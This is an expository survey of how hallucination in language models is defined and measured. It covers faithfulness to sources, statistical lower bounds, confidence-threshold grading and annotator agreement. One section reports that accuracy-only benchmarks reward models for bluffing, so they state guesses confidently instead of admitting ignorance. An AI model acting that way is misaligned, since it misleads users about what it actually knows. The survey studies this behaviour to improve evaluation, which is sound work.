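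Both summaries pass the looser test. Its defenders could extend it to cover implied claims, such as the false implication that "the lease says so". But almost any unmarked statement in a summary implies that the document contains it, so the looser test would then become the strict one. It would be better to mark the addition, as in "local law also requires 30 days' notice". This wording no longer misleads anyone about the lease, though a strict judge would still count it as unsupported.

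### Whose knowledge, and from when?

Researchers have not agreed on what belongs in K. Ding and colleagues make this complaint about the "benign" category, and two summaries they relabelled illustrate it. One said that a passage was about the 2014 Booker Prize shortlist, when the passage stated only that it was the prize's 46th year. Bao's annotators all accepted the summary, perhaps without noticing that they needed outside knowledge to infer the year. The other said that a chemical plant's last explosion was in July 2013. The passage reported an explosion in that month, but confirming that there hasn't been one since requires outside knowledge.

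In practice, K is whatever the checker can look up, which may not be much. Qi and colleagues could match only 35.9% of the entities in their summaries to Wikidata, a large public database of facts. They had GPT-4o write the reference entries instead, and 94% of a sample of 50 were accurate.

In one of the errors, GPT-4o's entry for an article from 2016 described Donald Trump as the 45th president, an office he did not yet hold. The opposite error, adding outdated information, is also common in models whose training ended before the article appeared. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, tested PEGASUS, a summariser trained on text from before 2020, on BBC articles from 2020 to 2022 about politicians whose positions had changed. They labelled about 40% of its summaries as containing outdated information, such as "Prime Minister David Cameron" in a summary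 of an article about the pandemic. The figure was only 4% for a version of PEGASUS trained on references that stay closer to their sources and tested on similar CNN articles. The articles were chosen to be hard and the system is old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

Cheang and colleagues deal with the problem by judging truth as of the day the article appeared. This rule is sensible for news, but someone summarising a 2016 article today might well want to tell readers that the candidate later won. So K needs a date as well as a boundary, and the right date depends on the reader.

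### What an instruction settles

Stating the task resolves much of the dispute. If the instruction is to use only the source, a true addition violates it, however helpful it is. Liu and colleagues' prompt for summarising European Union law forbids any information or legal interpretation that is not in the document. Three of their other prompts also rule out outside information. The exception was the prompt for research papers, which asked for plain-language explanations of technical terms. Research papers were also the dataset on which human summaries had scored worse on the source-only check. However, the human summaries came from existing datasets, so their writers had never seen these prompts and cannot have disobeyed them.

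An instruction can define what counts as a fault, but it doesn't ensure that models comply. Ding and colleagues' prompt told models to stick to the passage, yet some of the models' sentences still depended on outside knowledge. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were clearly unfaithful and another 16% were classed as uncertain, mostly because they needed outside knowledge. GPT-5's hallucination rate on the same summaries could therefore be from 6% to 22%, depending on how strictly a judge treats the uncertain sentences.

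The two sides still disagree about what to do when someone pastes in an article and asks for a summary without saying whether they want background, as most people do. The strict default protects readers who will take every sentence as a report of the article, while the looser one helps those who mainly want to understand the event. For unmarked additions, the strict default seems safer because readers may never find out that something was added, whereas they can ask for background if they want it.

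The two sides also disagree about additions that are right by luck. Suppose a program adds an opening year to its summaries of 1,000 articles about libraries, and 900 of the years are right. On the looser view it has made 100 errors, but on the strict view it has made 1,000, because the articles supported none of the years. Cao and colleagues' probabilities partly support the looser view, since a model that assigns much higher probability to the true years than to the false ones is not simply guessing. But the reader sees only the year, which is stated just as confidently when it is wrong.

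## The view that a hallucination is a confident false statement

On this view, a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, whether or not the model was given a source. A chatbot asked when the Elm Street library opened, without being given the newspaper item or any other document, may wrongly answer "1958". The answer can't be unfaithful, because there is no source, but most people would now call it a hallucination.

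The word acquired this sense in stages. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* recounts that researchers in machine translation used it for translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to any span that the document did not support. As models improved, many authors expanded what counted as the source to include databases and general knowledge. By July 2021, Meta was warning that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) takes its definition from Merriam-Webster's 2023 entry, which describes "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI program.

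*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which OpenAI released in September 2025, gives a detailed theory of such errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The 2025 version opens with a question about Kalai's birthday. The prompt asked for the date only if the model knew it, but DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts, though the birthday is in autumn.

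### Judging statements and generating them

The theory starts with a model that has just finished pretraining, and assumes that every statement in its training text was true. Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks for this model, generating statements and labeling statements as valid or as errors. In the labeling task, half of the statements are true and drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked at random.

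Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| their sizes. The model labels a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, and err_test is the share of test statements that it mislabels. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in real text.

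The factor of two comes from the two ways to fail the test. One is an error above the threshold, which makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but which the model generates with more than twice that probability, over 1/|E|. The other is a true statement below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up a tenth of real text, and therefore a twentieth of the test. A calibrated model also places a tenth of its probability below the threshold. The true statements there have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the tenth must go to errors.

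For example, a person's birthday may never appear in the training text. Of the 365 possible statements of that birthday, one is true and 364 are false. A model with no information about the date gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels them all errors. It is wrong only about the true statement, but that statement makes up half the test, so err_test is 0.5. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.997, which is almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

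A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. The model puts all its probability on that reply, so if the reply never appears in the training text, δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero.

### Facts that appear once

Nobody can count the facts missing from a training set, but Kalai and Vempala used a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how much is missing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%.

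The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new. A calibrated model therefore reserves about a fifth of its probability for birthdays it has never seen. Since it has no way to tell which dates are right, nearly all of that probability goes to wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala proved this for models that generate text without a prompt, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to models that can abstain. With at least 99% probability,

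$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by N, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays).

Both versions of the theory use the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is true only for very large training sets. With perfect calibration, the formula gives a lower bound on the error rate of only 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly s, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

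The theory correctly predicts that models rarely get capital cities or Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text repeats these facts. It explains errors in references to books and articles less well. Kalai and Vempala point out that a publication usually appears in several places, such as its author's CV and various indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent one. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers were once fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited nonexistent cases. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

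"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also attributes counting errors to a poor fit between model and task. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found the one D.

### What the bounds do not show

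*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes its claim only about calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI gives a simple counterexample, a program that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Training after pretraining can also make a model less calibrated and more truthful. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning.

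The bound for facts that appear once also requires the facts to be arbitrary. The proof treats each correct answer as random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, so it doesn't cover arithmetic or anything else a model could work out from a pattern. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and has the same mix of questions that users ask. Kalai and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic and argue, plausibly but without proof, that models would probably make more errors without it.

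The theorems also do not support one definition of hallucination over another. The general bound holds for any division of plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Kalai and colleagues say they chose this approach to avoid arguments about definitions. If the errors were defined as all summaries that their sources do not support, the same bound would hold for unfaithful summaries.

However, the bound would reveal very little about them. A good enough model could tell from the newspaper item whether Mayor Ruiz opposed or backed the closure, so it could get every such case right in the labelling test, even if it had never encountered Ruiz in training. With no test errors, the bound would be zero or less. Kalai and Vempala themselves see no clear statistical argument that errors against a supplied document must occur, because a program could check its output against the document and discard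 the mistakes. This assumes that the check is reliable.

The opening year, by contrast, may have appeared once in an old local newspaper, and if so it is the kind of fact the theory covers. The bound therefore helps explain why a summariser that adds a year might write 1958, but not why it would write that Ruiz "backed" the closure.

If hallucinations are confident false statements, some faithful summaries also count as hallucinations. If the newspaper got the vote wrong, a summary that repeats "7 to 4" would be a hallucination, even though it reports its source accurately, as a summary should.

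### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training can remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining, just as it does for a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave a little.

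Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to score the answers accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

This is positive only if p is greater than t. Take a threshold of 0.75, at which a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model with a 60% chance of being right. Its expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If errors cost nothing, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6. (The 2025 version gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.)

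| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, once used in the SAT, an American university entrance test. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty, and doing this in the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests just for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, how well a cautious or bold model scores depends on the penalty chosen, and developers can argue about which penalty is fair. If the penalty is stated, the same model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

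They tested how scoring affects a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's accuracy on short factual questions from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models, all leading systems of late 2025, showed the same pattern. Under the rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so never answering would have scored higher.

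This shows that the choice of score can determine whether a safeguard looks worthwhile, but not how much of the remaining hallucination comes from benchmarks. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical models, one selected for accuracy and the other for a score that penalises errors. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess 1958".

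Abstaining also doesn't supply the missing knowledge. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* gives the example of a program that has to submit a web form but has no record of the "Submit" button. Reporting uncertainty would avoid a false statement, but the program still couldn't submit the form. Searching for the answer helps, though OpenAI notes that ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. *I-CALM* (2026) addresses these incentives and tries to encourage abstention without retraining the model.

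### Does the error survive rewording?

In the scoring rule, confidence is the model's probability of being right, but to readers, a confident answer is one with no hedge or warning. A model can answer "1958" without a hedge even if it has only a 5% chance of being right.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the second sense and argue that researchers should reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that express no doubt. A reader who sees "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1958" has a reason to check the date. They examined 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, however tentative, while 21% meant unfaithfulness to a source and 4% meant inconsistency within a response. In a small survey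 of 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, all but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

Kim and colleagues then divide hallucinations according to whether asking the question differently produces the right answer. They vary the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version gets the right answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from experiments in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. If every version gets a wrong answer and no answer expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation".

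For the Elm Street library, if the first answer is 1958 and a rewording produces 1931, the error is a semantic illusion. If the rewordings produce 1958, 1962 and 1947, it is a confabulation. If they never produce the right year but one produces "I don't know", Kim and colleagues classify the case as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination.

They applied the test to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answering trivia and other factual questions without documents. The results depended heavily on the instructions:

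| Instructions tried | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Also "If uncertain, say: I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The distinction between semantic illusions and confabulations had some practical value. Seven existing methods that look for signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. The methods never saw the reworded questions, and the gap also appeared with methods that do no rewording, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because semantic illusions are fixable by definition.

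But a correct answer to one rewording is weak evidence that the model has the fact stored. A model that picks at random from twenty plausible years each time has about a 40% chance of hitting the right one at least once in ten tries, and about a 79% chance in thirty. Its guess would then count as a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues accept part of this. They describe the labels as diagnostic, and note that trying more versions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. They recommend about ten rewordings, because by then the labels mostly agree with those from thirty.

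The labels can also conflict with their own definition. If the model answers "1958" with no hedge but answers "I don't know" to a different prompt, the label is expressed uncertainty, although the user received a confident falsehood. If the model first answers "I don't know" but gives 1931 when the question is reworded, the label is semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination, although the user received an honest reply. The labels describe how a model handles a question across many prompts, so they can't replace a judgement of the answer the user read.

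### Confabulation, fabrication or bullshit

Kim and colleagues borrow "confabulation" from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with false accounts without intending to deceive. Some researchers want it to replace "hallucination", since a program that gives the wrong year hasn't perceived anything. Others prefer "fabrication", the choice of about 40% of researchers in an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, though that word can suggest an intention to deceive. Both words suit an invented opening year, but they don't suit the summary in which Ruiz "backed" the closure, because there the program misreported correct information from the newspaper item.

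The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue for the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They write that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs", so that even their true statements are true by accident. The term has an advantage over "confident falsehood" because it covers a guessed date whether the guess is right (1931) or wrong (1958). It also fits pretraining, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true.

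It fits less well after that. A calibrated model's probabilities carry some information about which answers are right, and a benchmark that gives points only for correct answers rewards truth but not admitting ignorance. The result is closer to a student bluffing in an exam, the comparison OpenAI uses.

The computer scientist Mary Shaw instead objects that "hallucination" makes plain errors sound like the quirks of a mind. That is a fair complaint about how companies describe their products. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* replies that the term is now too entrenched to ban. A new word also wouldn't settle the main disagreement, which is over what to compare the text with.

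### Choosing what to compare the text with

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* defines hallucination relative to a reference world, such as a document, a database or the state of a chess game. Once an evaluator has chosen the reference world and a rule for handling conflicts, each claim in the output is true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. The answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

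*HalluLens* separates hallucination from factuality by using the model's training data as the reference. If a model's training ended before the council voted to close the library, its answer that no one has made that decision is outdated but not a hallucination. This fairly assesses how the model used the information it had. However, outside researchers can rarely inspect the training data, and a user who needs to know about the library is misinformed either way.

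The four summaries of the library item show how much the unified definition settles. The faithful paraphrase passes whatever the reference world. The other three get different verdicts depending on the choices:

| Reference world | Ruiz "backed" the closure | Opened in 1931 (true) | Opened in 1958 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper item; anything it omits is unknown | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
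| The newspaper item; anything it omits is false | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| The newspaper item and the town's history | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

If everything the item omits counts as false, the definition gives the same verdicts as the strict view. Adding the town's history gives the looser view's verdicts. If omitted facts are treated as unknown, the definition matches neither view, because even the wrong year isn't counted as a hallucination. This is surprising, since the definition is meant to include the earlier ones. The worked examples in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* don't settle whether omitted facts are false or unknown. One, about a company's earnings, stipulates that the article is complete, which suggests that anything missing from it is false. In another, about a fictional country, the document doesn't mention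 the population, and an invented figure counts as unknown.

Treating omissions as false also makes "The library opened in 1931" false and therefore "The library did not open in 1931" true, although the newspaper item supports neither. The strict view avoids this problem because it requires only checking whether the source supports a claim, without deciding whether the claim is false.

The formal test and the accompanying discussion also differ on whether the cause of an error matters. The test depends only on whether the output contains a false claim. The discussion reserves "hallucination" for cases where the model's internal picture of the world is wrong, and excludes those where training has taught an uncertain model to sound sure. The reader who gets "1958" sees the same false claim in both cases. The bluffs that Kalai and colleagues describe therefore count as hallucinations under the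 formal test, but the discussion excludes them.

So the unified definition restates the choice between the earlier views without settling it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* concedes most of this, including that rules for conflicts can be subjective and that someone still has to decide how to split a text into claims. It argues that every evaluation already depends on these choices, which usually go unstated. Stating them would show whether two hallucination rates measure the same thing, but it would not settle whether an editor should keep the true year in the summary.

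## Can readers agree on what a source supports?

To measure a hallucination rate, researchers apply a definition of hallucination to generated texts. They either count the faults that people find or use a detector, which they test against people's labels. If two readers of the same article would label a summary differently, the rate depends partly on who does the labelling.

### From reading to a label

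An annotator compares a generated text with its source and records what the source does not support. The annotator can judge a span, a clause or atomic claim, a sentence, or the whole summary. For the library summary that ends "which opened in 1931", one annotator might mark those four words, while another, asked to score the whole summary, might give it 4 out of 5.

For long summaries, researchers have mostly asked for one verdict on the whole text. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) found 44 papers in which people had judged summaries of at least 150 words. In 37 of them, people judged each summary as a whole, and only 12 reported how well the annotators agreed. Krishna and colleagues then had people judge the same summaries both as a whole and clause by clause, with three annotators for each. When annotators scored summaries of science fiction stories as a whole, their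 scores for the same summary had a standard deviation of 18.5 points out of 100. This fell to 6.8 when the researchers averaged each annotator's clause verdicts instead. Part of the drop comes from the averaging, because random errors in many small verdicts tend to cancel out. Clause verdicts also show where the alleged error is, so someone else can check it.

The choice of annotators can matter even more. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) collected 96 language-model summaries of short stories. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled 97% of them faithful. Freelancers hired through Upwork labelled 64% faithful, and the researchers labelled 45% faithful. The measured hallucination rate for the same summaries was therefore 3%, 36% or 55%, depending on who labelled them.

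### Combining several opinions

Most studies collect more than one label per text and then need a rule for combining them. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had three Mechanical Turk workers judge whether each of 400 texts was consistent with its source. Their published figures imply this distribution:

| Workers who found an inconsistency | Share of texts |
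|---|---|
| None | 36.4% |
| One | 39.4% |
| Two | 19.8% |
| Three | 4.4% |

63.6% of the texts count as unfaithful if one worker's objection is enough, 24.2% if a majority must object, and 4.4% if all three workers must object.

Standard test sets use different rules to decide whether a summary is faithful. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes how TRUE, a widely used collection, converted human ratings of two sets of news summaries to yes-or-no labels. In SummEval, a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. In QAGS, a sentence passes if two of three annotators accept it, and a summary counts as faithful only if every sentence passes.

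### Agreement beyond chance

The workers in Nahum's study agreed in 60.5% of pairwise comparisons. That sounds respectable until one asks how often they would have agreed by labelling at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each annotator kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose two annotators label 100 summaries:

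| | B: faithful | B: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **A: faithful** | 82 | 8 |
| **A: unfaithful** | 8 | 2 |

The two readers agree on 84 of the 100 summaries. But each labels 90% of summaries faithful, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each had labelled half the summaries unfaithful and they still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

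Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the table, alpha is about 0.12. Alpha can handle any number of annotators, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, is only 0.07 for the Mechanical Turk workers.

Both statistics fall when one label is rare, as the example shows. As models improve and unfaithful summaries become less common, kappa can drop even if annotators agree just as often, so a study needs to report the raw percentage of agreement too.

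Agreement can be very high when the task is easier because annotators don't have to search a document for something that might not be there. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared models' answers with verified correct answers and supporting evidence, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models.

### Two per cent of claims, a third of summaries

The unit of counting changes the rate even when every annotator agrees. Suppose 2% of atomic claims are unsupported and errors occur independently. The chance that a text with n claims contains at least one error is

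$$1 - 0.98^n$$

| Unit | Claims in it | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1 | 2% |
| Sentence | 5 | 10% |
| Summary of four sentences | 20 | 33% |
| Summary of ten sentences | 50 | 64% |

These lengths are realistic. *Averaging Bias* used a language model to split sentences from two sets of summaries into claims, and found about five claims per sentence on average. One developer could therefore accurately report that 98% of its model's claims are supported, while a rival accurately reports that a third of the same model's summaries contain a hallucination.

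Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because a model that confuses two people early in a summary may get several later claims wrong for the same reason. If errors always came in pairs within a summary, the same 2% of claims would affect at most 20% of the 20-claim summaries instead of 33%. The share of summaries with an error therefore depends on how errors cluster as well as on the share of claims that are wrong.

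### FaithBench and its hard cases

FaithBench, released in 2024 and published in 2025, tries to record disagreement instead of hiding it. Bao and colleagues took summaries by ten language models from a public hallucination leaderboard and ran five detectors on them. They reasoned that annotators' time was wasted on obvious hallucinations, which software could already catch, so they kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed unsuitable passages, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained. (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) gives the number of passages as 75.)

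Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans and gave each a label. "Unwanted" hallucinations are clear faults, "benign" ones are clear additions that a reader would accept, and "questionable" ones are cases that people would classify differently. Each summary received the worst label that the annotator had given any of its spans, ranked from benign (mildest) through questionable to unwanted (worst).

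After the annotators discussed their disagreements, their agreement (alpha) was 0.75 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted", 0.68 when benign cases counted as consistent, and 0.58 with "questionable" as a third category. When they worked alone before the discussion, agreement was as low as 0 in some cases. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that even experienced professionals can miss hallucinations.

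The rates depend heavily on which labels count:

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Command-R | 74% | 84% | 93% |

GPT-4o has the lowest rate if only unwanted hallucinations count, but GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest if benign ones count as well. Including benign hallucinations also moves Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fourth place to joint seventh, because the worst hallucination in about a fifth of its summaries was benign.

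These percentages don't measure how often ordinary summaries contain hallucinations, even for the models of 2024. Suppose detectors disagree on 100 of 1,000 summaries, and hallucinations appear in 50 of those 100 and in 20 of the other 900. The overall rate is 7%, but a test set of only the disputed summaries would show 50%. Some of the leaderboard's passages were also written to trick models, for example by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. Bao and colleagues warn that the rates and the ranking hold only for hard cases.

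### One bad sentence in a good summary

*Averaging Bias* tests whether existing whole-summary labels follow the strict rule that one unsupported sentence fails the summary. Five LLM judges labelled each sentence 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful), and each summary was scored by both the minimum and the mean of its sentence labels. For a summary with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one, the minimum is 0, as the strict rule requires, while the mean is 0.67. If annotators apply the strict rule and the judges are accurate enough, the whole-summary labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

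On two of four test sets, the labels correlated better with the mean for all five judges. On the other two, the correlation with the mean was higher for three of the five, often only slightly. These correlations are weaker evidence about people than they appear. One of the two clear results comes from HaluEval, whose builders treated existing reference summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful counterparts, so its labels don't record annotators' verdicts. The other comes from a test set where more than half of the sentences sampled for checking were fragments or otherwise unclear.

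A manual check of disputed sentences in the two remaining test sets is more convincing. All five judges objected to at least one sentence in 2% and 7% of the summaries labelled "faithful". A researcher reviewed the disputed sentences and confirmed 10 of 13 as unfaithful in one set and 5 of 10 in the other. Some were only leftover text from web pages, such as a link to football news. Others were real errors, such as a summary that put Barcelona six points clear when the article said the manager was six games from winning the title.

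Annotators also sometimes accept a sentence that contains an unsupported claim. They accepted one saying that a resolution had unanimous support, although the source said only that "the ayes have it". In two further datasets, all five judges rejected at least one claim in 10% to 14% of the sentences that annotators had accepted. A review of 20 of these sentences confirmed an error in nine.

The paper's title suggests that annotators forgive a bad sentence if the rest of the summary is good, but the same pattern would appear if they overlooked some bad sentences. An annotator who applies the strict rule but notices each bad sentence only half the time will reject 50% of summaries with one bad sentence and 88% of those with three. The labels will then partly follow the mean, even though the annotator did no averaging. Under either explanation, a whole-summary label is most likely to miss an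 error when it is the only one in the summary.

### Errors that one protocol finds and another misses

Annotators can still miss errors when the text is split into sentences. Subbiah and colleagues had three Upwork freelancers label every sentence of the 96 story summaries, and counted a summary as unfaithful if two of them rejected the same sentence. Fleiss's kappa was 0.85, and most researchers would accept labels with that level of agreement as reliable. By these labels, 36.5% of the summaries were unfaithful.

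The three researchers then labelled the summaries themselves and discussed every disagreement. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries. In a third protocol, GPT-4 suggested possible errors and new freelancers decided whether each was real. The researchers reviewed and merged the results, and classified 60 summaries, or 62.5%, as unfaithful.

| Protocol | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | Found by this protocol alone |
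|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 2 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 4 |
| Freelancers checking GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 6 |

In one story, a man rejects a woman's advances and his husband tells her, "Get lost, Karen." In the summary, the first man calls her a Karen, and only the freelancers who were given GPT-4's suggestions noticed the error. But using GPT-4 also led to about 15 false alarms, because its suggestions sometimes convinced people that a correct statement was wrong.

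High agreement therefore doesn't show that annotators found the errors, since they can agree by overlooking the same ones. The gap may be this large only in fiction, where readers have to work out who is speaking and what is meant. The merged labels also include every error that any protocol found and that was kept after review, so they were bound to raise the rate. But the researchers' review suggests that most of the increase was real.

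### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Test sets that researchers have used for years contain the same kinds of mistakes. Nahum and colleagues sampled 160 items from each of four such sets. Two experts then re-examined every item on which a group of language models disagreed with the original label. They found wrong labels in 17% of the items from Maynez's summarisation study, 21% of those from a dialogue dataset, and 6% to 8% of those from the other two sets. The true figures could be higher, because the experts never saw items where the models and the original label made the same mistake.

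Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, separated wrong labels from ambiguous cases in 1,749 pairs of documents and statements they collected from 14 test sets. Language models flagged 344 labels as suspicious, and people then inspected them. Of these, 117 were wrong (6.7% of the whole collection) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). The models were wrong about the other 68. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on knowing that the "Red Devils" in the statement and "United" in the document are both Manchester United.

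Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined 16% to the original test sets, partly because they had already discarded many vague statements. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items still changed the ranking of detectors.

Labels can be wrong in either direction. In Seo's collection, the number of statements labelled as supported rose from 872 to 897 although the collection shrank, so more corrections changed a label to "supported" than away from it. By contrast, when Atasoy and colleagues had two people re-examine disputed labels in SummEval and QAGS, the reviewers found a hallucination in 73% and 83% of the cases, respectively. However, the reviewers could read explanations from the language models whose output had contradicted the labels, and GPT-4's false alarms in the story study show how persuasive such explanations can be.

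### Oversight or real ambiguity?

Discussion helps to distinguish oversights from real disagreements, because someone who has overlooked an error will usually accept it once a colleague points it out. Nahum's two experts first agreed on 76% of 222 difficult items, with a kappa of 0.49. After discussion they agreed on 93%, with a kappa of 0.85, having settled about 39 of their 54 disagreements. In 69% of the label changes, an expert went from accepting a text to rejecting it, usually because the other had found an inconsistency. The experts may have changed some labels out of politeness, but the direction of the changes suggests that oversight was the main cause of the disagreements they settled.

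Careless annotators can also mark errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of the annotators who marked spans passed the attention checks. Specialists who reviewed a sample of the marked spans found no error in slightly over half of them.

Asking annotators for reasons is a more demanding way to identify ambiguity. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain their labels for 500 entailment questions and later judge whether each explanation was valid. If two different labels both have valid explanations, the disagreement is real, whereas a label without a valid explanation is a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that the second round was blinded and took place two months later, which makes it harder for annotators to simply defend their earlier answers.

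*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with people mainly on texts that people also disagree about, and infers that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions. That is plausible, but errors that are hard to spot would produce the same pattern.

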